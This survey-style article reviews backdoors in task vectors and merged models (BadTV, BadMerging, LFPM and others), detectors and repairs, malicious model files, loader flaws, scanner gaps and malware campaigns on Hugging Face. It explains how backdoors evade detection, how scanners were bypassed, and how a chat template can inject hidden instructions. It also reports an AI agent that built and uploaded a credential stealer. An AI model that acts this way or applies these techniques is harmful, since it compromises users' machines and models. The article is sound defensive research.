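Someone who subtracts a traffic-sign vector no longer wants the model to recognise traffic signs. After a BadTV subtraction, the model gets about one sign in twenty right even without a trigger, so an attacker who makes it misread a sign gains almost nothing and takes away only an ability the user chose to give up. Hsu and colleagues reasonably treat the low accuracy as evidence that forgetting worked, but it also means that their high success rates measure an attack on a task the user has abandoned.

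The user would be harmed if the trigger also affected the tasks the model still performs. Suppose the model's remaining task is classifying CIFAR-100 pictures. The attacker's class is a type of traffic sign, which isn't among the labels the user gives CLIP, so the model can't output it. The trigger might still push a picture towards some wrong label, but success rates for the traffic-sign task don't measure that. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) describes a similar gap in research on CLIP backdoors generally. Researchers usually test an attack only on the task it was designed for, so it's unclear whether the same model is dangerous in other uses.

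Users could also notice the attack if it damages the model's remaining tasks. If subtraction has pushed every picture towards one traffic sign, the model may have become worse at everything else. Ilharco and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy after each subtraction to check for such damage. Hsu and colleagues report accuracy on the user's other image task only for addition. For language models, they report average scores of 64.49 and 63.68 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, probably for addition and subtraction respectively. They consider the loss minimal but don't give the models' scores before the attack.

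A backdoor that survived subtraction would be much more serious if it restored the ability the user had tried to remove. For example, a company might subtract a face-recognition vector to comply with a privacy law, while a trigger still let an attacker identify people in photographs. BadTV's standard attack can't do this, because its trigger always makes the model predict one fixed class. The hijacking version comes closer, since it leaves a working classifier inside a model that appears to have lost one, but Hsu and colleagues used it to hide a different task, not to recover the subtracted one.

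## Tests of whether poisoned weights can be detected or repaired

A downloader can't show by testing that a model has no backdoor. None of the detectors Hsu and colleagues tried reliably found the BadTV attack. Newer detectors that read an adapter's weights have done much better, though on simpler attacks. Several repairs lower an attack's success rate, but most also reduce the model's accuracy somewhat, and research groups have reported very different losses for the same repair.

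### What ordinary testing can show

If a user runs a downloaded traffic-sign model on 10,000 ordinary pictures and sees nothing suspicious, that is good evidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 pictures of the same sort. This test is not evidence about how the model behaves on pictures with a trigger, because the attacker chooses those and the sample contained none.

A user can't feasibly find a trigger by trying every possible pattern. In the BadTV experiments on traffic signs, the BadNets trigger was a patch of 9 by 9 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁸¹ patterns, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, for a single position in the picture. A computer that tested a million pictures a second would need about 77 billion years. On the other datasets the patch was only 3 by 3 pixels, but with three colour channels of 256 levels each, there are still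 256²⁷ possible patterns, or about 10⁶⁵. The user also doesn't know the trigger's size or position, and an attack such as Blend spreads its pattern over the whole picture.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, so a better test wouldn't always help.

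Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a signature check to a finished classifier. If an input contains a valid signature, hidden in tiny changes to its values, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Someone who can only send inputs has no practical way to find an input that the altered classifier treats differently, because that would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as much of internet security does. The proof doesn't cover people who can read the weights, as hub users can, since they might notice the added check.

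The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and training changes only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from an altered distribution. Without the secret key, no efficient test can distinguish them from ordinary random weights, provided that a mathematical problem about lattices is as hard as cryptographers believe.

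A fine-tuned CLIP model is far deeper than that network, and an attacker who poisons it doesn't choose the starting weights, because the base model is public and the user can subtract it. The proofs therefore show that no detector can be guaranteed to work on every model, but they don't settle whether one could catch the poisoned task vectors described so far.

### Detectors tried on BadTV

Most detectors look for side effects of a backdoor instead of trying triggers at random. Trigger reconstruction, the method behind Neural Cleanse, uses the model's gradients to search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to a given class. It repeats the search for each class and flags any class that needs an unusually small patch. Activation clustering compares the network's internal activations for pictures with the same label, since pictures with a trigger tend to form a separate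 group. It needs examples that contain the trigger, which usually means the original training data, which hubs rarely have. Weight analysis needs no inputs, because it compares the size or structure of the weight changes with those of clean models.

Hsu and colleagues gave the defender both the poisoned vector and the merged model, which combined a traffic-sign task with CIFAR-100. Six standard detectors (Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, ABS, ULP, MM-BD and BAN) missed the backdoor, as did SEER, which was designed for models like CLIP.

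SampDetox and BProm, two methods that don't depend on the type of classifier, had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of about 0.63. This means they would give a randomly chosen poisoned case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hsu and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. First, many detectors expect the outputs of an ordinary classifier, but CLIP compares encodings of images and sentences. Second, BadTV's two backdoors partly cancel each other's traces in the activations. The first reason would apply to any backdoor in CLIP, and they cite earlier work in which standard defences failed on such models. They don't report how the six standard detectors perform on a plain BadNets backdoor in the same CLIP model, so it isn't clear how much of the failure is due to BadTV's design.

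They also found little sign of poisoning in the weights. The norm, which measures a task vector's overall size, was 328.95 for a clean traffic-sign vector, 327.25 for one poisoned with Blend and 328.96 for one poisoned with Narcissus. The spectra of one attention layer's weights looked nearly identical too.

Another test compared image encodings with the encodings of class names and had an AUROC of 0.3743. Hsu and colleagues treat this low value as a failure, but an AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards. Reversing it would give about 0.63, the same weak signal as the other two methods.

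The BadTV paper concludes that any detector that looks for a single, additive anomaly is "fundamentally ineffective" against its attack. The experiments don't establish this, since they examined a few weight statistics one at a time and didn't include a detector trained on a large collection of clean and poisoned vectors.

### Reading adapters before merging them

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for poisoned language-model adapters. An adapter trained to give one fixed response to a trigger should concentrate its weight changes in a few directions. The group therefore computed five statistics for the changes to each of four attention matrices in one late layer, including the norm and the share of the change along its strongest direction. They fitted a simple classifier to these 20 numbers, using 400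 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

The detector correctly classified all of the 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in a test on unseen examples. It was equally accurate for versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with two to three billion parameters. The norm alone distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones poorly, with an average AUROC between 0.57 and 0.61, so the nearly equal norms in BadTV don't show that a combination of statistics would fail.

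The test used only 50 clean adapters per base model, so even a perfect score is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. Each poisoned test adapter had a single backdoor, and the triggers were the same two as in the training set, the phrase "Important update:" and the rare token "cf". Anyone checking adapters for another base model would first have to build a new labelled collection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and acknowledge that one who did could try to spread the change more evenly.

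Norms worked much better in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), where simple norm statistics perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. That detector used all 196 matrices the adapter changed, which may explain the difference. But an adapter's norm also depends on training time and the amount of training data, so a norm threshold chosen for one collection of adapters may not work on another.

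A language model can also inspect weights for backdoors. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, to write code. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the generated code send its web requests to a different host. A script subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, identified the words most affected by the change and listed them in a one-page table. A large language model then read the table and a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose, and judged whether the fine-tuning had done anything else that mattered for security.

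It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. But it found none of 48 backdoored adapters, and it never found a backdoor that changed a single character of the host name. Bulut couldn't show that the language model did better than a short rule-based script reading the same page, and didn't test the method against an attacker who knew how it worked.

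The same language model caught more backdoors when it was given a list of words that fine-tuning had made more likely. The list comes from running both the base and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary coding tasks, which takes little compute. With it, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters without being given the trigger. A backdoor can therefore be detectable in a model's probabilities even when its answers look normal. People who know the exact base model can check for these changes, which an ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure.

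False alarms would still be a problem on a large hub. Seven in 320 is about 2.2%, and at that rate, checking the 191,072 declared fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues counted on Hugging Face would produce about 4,200 false alarms. A company checking three models before merging them could handle that rate much more easily.

### Adding clean vectors or lowering the scaling factor

Arora and others proposed weakening backdoors by merging a suspect model with clean ones. Hsu and colleagues tested this by adding a traffic-sign vector backdoored with BadTV to models that already contained several clean vectors. With three clean vectors, the attack's success rate fell to 13.99% for a BadNets version and 11.89% for a version using WaNet, which slightly warps the image. Stronger triggers raised these rates to 49.8% and 55.77%. The version using the Blend attack weakened less than the other two.

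With seven clean tasks, the success rate fell sharply in every configuration but one, in which λ was low and the two hidden backdoors used different types of attack. Hsu and colleagues argue that adding clean tasks isn't a practical defence. At a high λ, merging more than four clean tasks badly damages accuracy even without poisoning, so users would choose either a lower λ or fewer tasks.

That is a good answer for high values of λ, since few people would want a merged model that does all its tasks badly, but it is weaker for low values. Hsu and colleagues consider a low λ acceptable to users, yet the success rate also fell at low λ when both backdoors used the same type of attack. An attacker can avoid this problem by mixing attack types, so users can't rely on clean vectors for protection. Still, calling the approach ineffective overstates the result. The approach did fail against model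 hijacking, where the hidden task still worked more than 80% of the time as the number of clean tasks grew.

Users can also weaken a suspect vector by lowering its scaling coefficient, λ. At λ = 0.2, BadTV's success rate fell substantially, even though Hsu and colleagues had optimised the attack for values from 0.1 to 1. They argue against this defence because it also lowers accuracy, which they report as 73.15% at λ = 0.2 with clean vectors alone.

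The size of that loss depends on which task they measured. They label the figure as accuracy on the user's existing task, which was CIFAR-100 in their other tests of defences. In a separate experiment at λ = 0.3, a model with the poisoned vector scored 79.85% on CIFAR-100. If the two figures are comparable, the lower λ reduces accuracy by about seven points, which a cautious user might accept. But an attacker who expects a small λ can enlarge the backdoor vector before publishing it, as LoBAM does.

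### Retraining and masking

Ordinary further training left BadTV's backdoor almost intact, and CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning method designed to remove backdoors from CLIP, did no better. A poisoned traffic-sign model started with a clean accuracy of 98.94% and an attack success rate of 100%. After CleanCLIP training on 1% of the clean traffic-sign data, its accuracy was 96.79% and the attack success rate was 99.34%. With 10% of the data, accuracy fell to 57.05%, but the attack still succeeded 94.86% of the time.

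Hsu and colleagues blame overfitting, but more data should normally reduce overfitting. In their test of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy stayed at about 99% with 10% of the data. The CleanCLIP settings may have been unsuitable, in which case the test is weak evidence of how well the method could work.

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents Defence-Aware Merging (DAM), which is designed to keep backdoors out of the merged model. DAM learns two masks, which are lists of weights to keep or suppress. One identifies weight changes that help several tasks, and the other isolates changes that may carry a backdoor. DAM adjusts the two masks in turn.

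Yang and colleagues report that DAM lowers attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points compared with existing merging methods, with a loss of about 1% in accuracy. This is a modest defence, since even a ten-point reduction would only lower an attack's success rate from 98% to 88%.

When Hsu and colleagues applied DAM to BadTV, clean accuracy collapsed to about 1%, no better than guessing among the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They connect this collapse with an attack success rate of 10%, but do not make clear how the two are related. A collapse this severe suggests that the masks removed far more than the backdoor. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, report a small reduction with the model still working, so the two groups may have used the method very differently.

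### Subtracting a backdoor vector

Pawlak and colleagues' defence, Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), relies on the similarity between backdoor vectors. The defender trains a backdoor with a simple trigger, such as a white square, and subtracts a scaled copy of its backdoor vector from the merged model. This is meant to cancel part of an unknown attack whose vector points in a similar direction. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or target class.

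When the researchers merged ten models for one task, IBVS with the BadNets pattern as the defender's trigger lowered BadMerging's success rate from 27.29% to 16.56% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.01% to 65.26% on ImageNet-100. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Subtracting more of a backdoor vector lowered the ImageNet-100 success rate to 50.74% but reduced accuracy by 0.71 points. IBVS did little against the researchers' own sparse backdoor vector, which still succeeded 89.21% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 99.89% on ImageNet-100. The researchers describe IBVS as a simple baseline for further research.

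Two other groups found IBVS less useful. *From Parameters to Feature Space* merged models for six different tasks and found that IBVS lowered average accuracy by 20.77 points, while BadMerging still succeeded 64.18% of the time. The difference in accuracy probably comes from what each group merged. A merge of ten models for one task can tolerate a small change because the models mostly agree, but models for six different tasks already interfere with each other, so subtracting another vector can do more damage.

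Hsu and colleagues tried IBVS on five types of BadTV attack, each at two strengths. The attack success rate fell to 5.92% for the weaker BadNets version but stayed above 80% in the other nine cases. This disagreement probably arises because IBVS relies on a resemblance that is stronger for inherent triggers. BadTV mostly uses patterns that the attacker chose independently of the base model, so the subtraction may have less to cancel.

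### Training a vector to counteract the backdoor

The strongest reported repair is Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), which *From Parameters to Feature Space* introduced at ICML 2026. The defender trains a new task vector that makes the model resist the backdoor, instead of estimating the backdoor and subtracting it.

First, the defender looks for disturbances to the input that change the merged model's internal features in the way a backdoor would, but leave the features needed for the correct answer alone. This takes 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and no knowledge of the trigger. The defender then trains a copy of the base model to answer correctly despite those disturbances, which gives an anti-backdoor vector τ_anti. The repaired model is

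θ_repaired = θ_pre + (1 − α)τ_merged + ατ_anti

where τ_merged is the sum of the scaled task vectors in the merged model, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the repair. Part of the protection may come from dilution, since the formula also scales down the poisoned vector by 1 − α.

The table compares LFPM with other repairs on the same six-task merge. SAU trains the model on deliberately disturbed inputs, while SAM and PAM retrain it so that small changes to its weights hardly affect the loss. The last column shows results against an attacker who knows how LFPM works and has trained the backdoor to resist it.

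| Repair | BadMerging success | Average accuracy | LoBAM success | Average accuracy | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42% | 63.62% | 86.12% | 58.36% | 99.96% |
| IBVS | 64.18% | 42.85% | 8.56% | 38.77% | 80.06% |
| SAU | 63.00% | 47.00% | 7.30% | 49.23% | 99.20% |
| SAM | 10.03% | 40.55% | 3.18% | 53.66% | 32.30% |
| PAM | 4.42% | 46.72% | 3.07% | 52.19% | 18.14% |
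| LFPM | 0.49% | 58.67% | 3.84% | 54.45% | 2.38% |

LFPM nearly eliminated the BadMerging backdoor but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. On the five tasks that the attacker wasn't targeting, it also reduced the average share of images on which the trigger changed the model's answer, from 69.64% to 9.85%. SAM and PAM worked about as well as LFPM against LoBAM.

The repair reduced accuracy much more on some tasks than on others, which the average doesn't show. Accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-100, but it fell from 62.16% to 45.66% on satellite images and from 43.05% to 33.28% on traffic signs. Someone who merged the models to classify satellite images might well reject the repaired version.

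The researchers designed the adapted attack themselves, so it is a weaker test than an attack by an independent group. They also didn't test LFPM against BadTV. BadMerging relies largely on a weakness in the base model, and training on disturbed inputs is a natural way to remove it. Patterns that work only because of the poisoned training, such as those in BadTV, might be harder for LFPM to find.

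## Tests of file formats, loading software and scanners

Opening a malicious model file can run code on the user's computer, with the user's own permissions, before the model answers anything. That code could copy passwords, cloud keys or private data. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, which changes the model's answers, this attack can be prevented fairly reliably by opening only files that contain nothing but numbers. But many popular models still come with riskier files, scanners miss some malicious ones, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around loading settings that were meant to be safe.

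### How a model file can run code

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects and the default for weights saved with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it with values from the file. These instructions normally rebuild arrays of weights, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs system commands. The commands run as soon as the user loads the file, even if they never use the model.

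An uploader can also put Python files next to the weights. This is often legitimate, since a model with a new design may need code that the standard libraries don't have. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Attackers also use this route. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a credential-stealing upload from November 2026.

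Settings files and templates can also create security risks. Most repositories include a settings file that lists the model's architecture and dimensions. The file is plain text and can't run by itself, but the program that reads it may act on its contents, for example by importing a function that the file names.

Chat models also need a template, a short script that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. GGUF files carry this template along with the weights. An altered template can steer the model without changing the weights by inserting instructions that the user never sees. If the loading program doesn't restrict what templates can do, a template may also be able to run code.

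### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains a description of each array (its name, number type and shape) followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, consider the format secure, citing independent audits. They also know of no dangerous operations in loading GGUF files, though a GGUF file could still contain a misleading chat template.

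Safetensors protects only the step of reading the weights. The repository may still contain Python files, settings and old pickle copies of the same model. The format also does not prevent backdoors in the weights themselves. If an attacker saves a BadTV model as safetensors, the user gets the same poisoned task vector as from a pickle file, and a scanner that looks for code will not detect it.

### How many models still use pickle

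Kellas and colleagues measured file formats on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. By March 2025, 16,661 repositories met that threshold. About 44.9% of them contained a pickle file, and 21% offered their weights only as pickle. The pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month, and downloads of repositories containing pickle were still rising.

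Since version 2.6, PyTorch's default loader for pickle files has been a restricted one called the weights-only unpickler. It allows a short, fixed list of functions and refuses any file that needs others. The group examined 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that this loader would refuse. If that share is typical of pickle-only repositories, users would have to choose between a less safe loader and another model for only about 3% of all the popular repositories.

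Some users don't know they are making this choice. The text-analysis library flair, for example, automatically turns off the restricted loader because its models need functions that the loader doesn't allow.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to load more of these models safely. It reads the source code of the library that produced a model to find which functions a genuine model of that type could need, and allows only those. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops the program only if it tries to use the placeholder. Analysing a library took a median of 14 seconds, and loading took only slightly longer than usual.

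They compared PickleBall with PyTorch's loader and two scanners, using 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models refused or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for forbidden actions | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows one fixed list of functions | 84 | 95 |
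| PickleBall | Allows a separate list for each library | 84 | 51 |

Both loaders blocked every malicious model, while the scanners missed between 11% and 48% of them. An allowlist of functions a file may call is safer than a blocklist, because an attacker needs only one dangerous function that the blocklist omits.

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. Both figures make loading look harder than it usually is, because the researchers deliberately chose libraries that add their own components to models. All 95 models that PyTorch's loader refused came from four libraries, and 44 of the 51 that PickleBall failed to load came from two versions of YOLO, a family of programs for recognising objects in pictures.

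PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models, but earlier scanning studies had already found 82 of them, so the collection may lack the attacks that are hardest to detect. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they know of no such attack on PickleBall. They also say it is not meant to stop backdoors in the weights.

### "Safe" settings and what users believe about them

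Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested the assumption that avoiding pickle makes a file safe. They reviewed five machine-learning libraries and five hubs, then looked for flaws in two formats that are advertised as safe and store a complete model rather than only its weights. They found six flaws, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code through a model file.

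Three of the flaws were in Keras, a library for building neural networks. Keras describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format, and has a "safe mode" that is on by default. In the first flaw, a model file could name a function from outside Keras, and the library would import and run it. Keras 3.9 restricted imports to trusted modules, but the researchers then found a second flaw, in which functions inside those modules could turn safe mode off. In the third, when a user requested safe mode for a file in an older Keras format, the library ignored the request without a warning. Keras fixed this in version 3.11.3.

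The other three flaws were in Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library. Skops requires the user to approve any unfamiliar components before it loads a file. Two of the flaws made it possible for a file to show the user one component and use another. In the third, part of the software switched to unsafe loading without a warning. Versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed all three flaws.

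JSON contains only data, but a program that builds arbitrary Python objects from JSON has much the same problem as one that reads pickle. Safetensors is safer mainly because its files can hold little besides arrays. Google's security team responded to a report of one of the Keras flaws by saying that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". That is a sensible rule for formats that store a whole model, but too pessimistic for a file of plain arrays.

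Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models. The researchers showed them short programs and asked how comfortable they would be running each one, on a scale from 1 to 10. For Keras, average comfort rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of people worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only setting raised average comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. Of the 53 people, 39 felt more comfortable with hubs that have scanners.

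Some increase is reasonable, since these settings block simple attacks. But the increase seems to have been larger for the setting with "safe" in its name than for the one with the narrower and more reliable function. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### Python files in model repositories

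In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted models that come with their own loading code. On Hugging Face they found 36,697 among 2,107,935 repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. Two much smaller hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, had 42 repositories between them, all with their own loading code.

The group collected 128,487 Python files and traced which ones could run while a model was loading. They checked those 67,009 files with three tools for finding insecure code and one for recognising malware.

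The tools produced many warnings but little sign of malware. On Hugging Face, the code checker Bandit flagged 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but 78% of its warnings were about a minor weakness in how programs check for errors. The malware tool flagged 7% of the repositories, and more than four fifths of its matches were for the signature of a 3D-graphics file format. These results suggest that careless code is much more common than malicious code. However, the tools look for known patterns, so they could miss well-hidden malware.

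Another checker, Semgrep, flagged 4.6% of the repositories, most often for unsafe loading of saved objects, including pickle. Someone who downloads safetensors weights but permits remote code may therefore still load pickle files.

None of the five hubs isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer when a model loads. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution, and Hugging Face is the only one of the five with documented automatic scanning. Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 developer discussions about permission to run remote code. Some developers thought the setting that grants this permission only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the repository, which stops later changes from reaching the user but doesn't make the chosen version safe.

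### The Transformers flaw disclosed in June 2026

Leaving trust_remote_code off didn't always stop the Transformers library from running remote code. With the flaw CVE-2026-4372, a model's settings file could name a second repository, and the library would download and run code from it. According to OSV's advisory, *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), the flaw has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and affects all versions before 5.3.0, so upgrading to 5.3.0 or later avoids it.

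Pluto Security, which found the vulnerability, gives a narrower and more precise range of affected versions than the advisory. *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* traces the vulnerable code to a change in version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, and says the attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels. The advice to upgrade is the same under either range.

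Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026. By Pluto Security's count, this was ten days after the report. The library now ignores the dangerous setting in downloaded files and requires permission before running kernels from outside an official collection. The release notes mentioned only an unspecified security vulnerability, among other repairs. The advisory appeared on 24 May, and Pluto Security announced its findings on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

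Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. That figure greatly overstates the number of people at risk, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and download counts include automated systems. The company reports no real attack that used the flaw.

Similar problems have turned up elsewhere:

- In April 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader (CVE-2025-32434) that let a specially made file run code.
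- OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw in Transformers 5.2.0, in which a model's settings overrode the user's refusal of remote code.
- Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in Hugging Face's library for image generators.
- CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) covers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 (CVE-2026-80047). In these versions, one function saves a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for permission. It doesn't run the file without consent, but the file stays there even if the user refuses. There was no patch when the note appeared on 1 September 2026, so upgrading to 5.3.0 doesn't solve this problem.

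### What Hugging Face's scanners catch

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It uses the general antivirus program ClamAV and its own Picklescan, which lists the functions that a pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, provide scanners designed for model files. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, JFrog's scanner tries to reduce false alarms by analysing what any code in a file does. A file's final label is the most severe result from any scanner.

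With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded eleven test files several weeks after the relevant flaws became public. Seven ran a harmless demonstration of an attack, and the other four did nothing suspicious.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Attack files flagged, of 7 | Harmless files flagged, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware of any kind | 0 | 0 |
| Picklescan | Suspicious imports in pickle files | 0 | 0 |
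| Protect AI | Known threats in model formats | 3 | 2 |
| JFrog | Harmful code in model files | 3 | 2 |
| Final label | The most severe of the above | 4 | 2 |

Combining scanners helped, since Protect AI and JFrog caught different files. But two attack files in the Skops format received the label "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported that format. A seventh file never received a final label because one scan didn't finish. Both false alarms were for Keras files with a kind of layer that can contain code but did nothing in this case.

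The test found specific gaps in the scanners, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary uploads, because the researchers chose new attacks on less common formats. Only one of the seven attack files was a pickle, so ModelScan's record in the PickleBall study is a better guide to how well scanning works on pickle files. Judging by that record, Trail of Bits exaggerates in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) when it writes that people who download models have "little to no protection", although a scan doesn't guarantee that a file is safe.

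Digregorio and colleagues report that by April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and flagged unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models, about one for every 27 repositories. If Protect AI's false-alarm rate is similar to ModelScan's 6.3%, many of these models are probably harmless. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* also warns that Hugging Face's "dangerous" label covers some harmless models and misses some malicious ones.

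Researchers regularly find ways to get malicious files past scanners, and the companies then update their scanners. After the first Keras flaw became public, for example, Protect AI added a check for it. An attacker who uses an unreported method has an advantage until the next update.

### Extracting a task vector without running the uploader's code

Computing a task vector requires far less from a repository than running the model, because subtraction uses only the arrays in the fine-tuned model and the matching arrays in the base. The user can download just the safetensors weights and read them with the safetensors library, without loading the whole repository through Transformers. After checking that the arrays' names and shapes match the base model's, the user can compute the task vector and add it to a trusted copy of the base.

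The merged model can then use the settings, chat template and code that came with the base. This avoids pickle and the uploader's Python files and settings. It would also have prevented an attack through CVE-2026-4372 by the fine-tuned model's uploader, since Transformers would never have read the uploader's settings file.

If the base model needs custom code, the user still has to trust its publisher, but adding task vectors from other uploaders doesn't require running their code. A fine-tuned model that needs different code from its base probably has a different architecture, so its weights may not give a usable task vector.

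The user of an adapter also needs its scaling constant, which is usually in a small settings file they can open as text. GGUF files are usually a poor source because most contain quantised weights.

Fine-tuned models sometimes come with pickle files that contain no weights. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with a pickle file that recorded the training settings. Anyone extracting a task vector can ignore such files.

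If the weights are available only as pickle, the user can load them with an up-to-date version of PyTorch's restricted loader, on an isolated machine or in a container with no passwords or network access, and then save the arrays as safetensors. If the loader rejects the file, looking for another model is safer than turning off the restriction.

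## Malicious uploads found on hubs

In the autumn of 2026, security researchers reported three campaigns that used fake or altered models on Hugging Face to spread malware. The attackers used Python code, chat templates and programs hidden in model files. None of the reports describes a backdoor in a model's weights. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a timeline of a separate incident, the July 2026 break-in at the hub's own systems.

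In early 2024, the security company JFrog scanned Hugging Face for known exploits and flagged around 100 models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. Rapid7, another security company, found PyTorch files there that, when loaded, installed remote access trojans, which let an outsider control the computer. Some malicious uploads may only have been experiments. According to heise's article *Hugging Face*, researchers found two malicious models that the site's scanners had missed, and the one they examined looked like a proof of concept.

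### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.

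The most popular fake, qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. It contained a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and no model. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server. The script ran only if the server's owner had allowed the repository's Python code to run, and it started before any weights would have loaded. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners on Hugging Face missed it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but didn't analyze what the Python code did.

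Pluto Security found the first wave through backup files that the attacker left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face later blocked qwen2-tiny too, but a copy under another account stayed online.

This campaign left clearer signs of real infections than the other two. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

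### A credential stealer published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, an account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", supposedly a fine-tuned version of a small Meta Llama model. Someone looking for a task vector for that base model might well have tried it. The repository contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. The code would run if a user allowed the model's Python files to run or loaded its pickle files unsafely.

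In *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, a report summarised by ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's machine and posted data from it to Hugging Face. The data included an API key and a database password, and showed that the agent was ARTEX, an attack tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

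Five hours later, the same account changed its name and uploaded a fake Mistral model that had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. Only two of the 13 posed as usable models. Nine tested how software loads a model's files, and the other two were for storing stolen data.

### Models armed after upload

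The five malicious repositories Düzgün found in the 26 November scan all contained GGUF files and came from two accounts. Düzgün published the results the next day under the project name Malspark.

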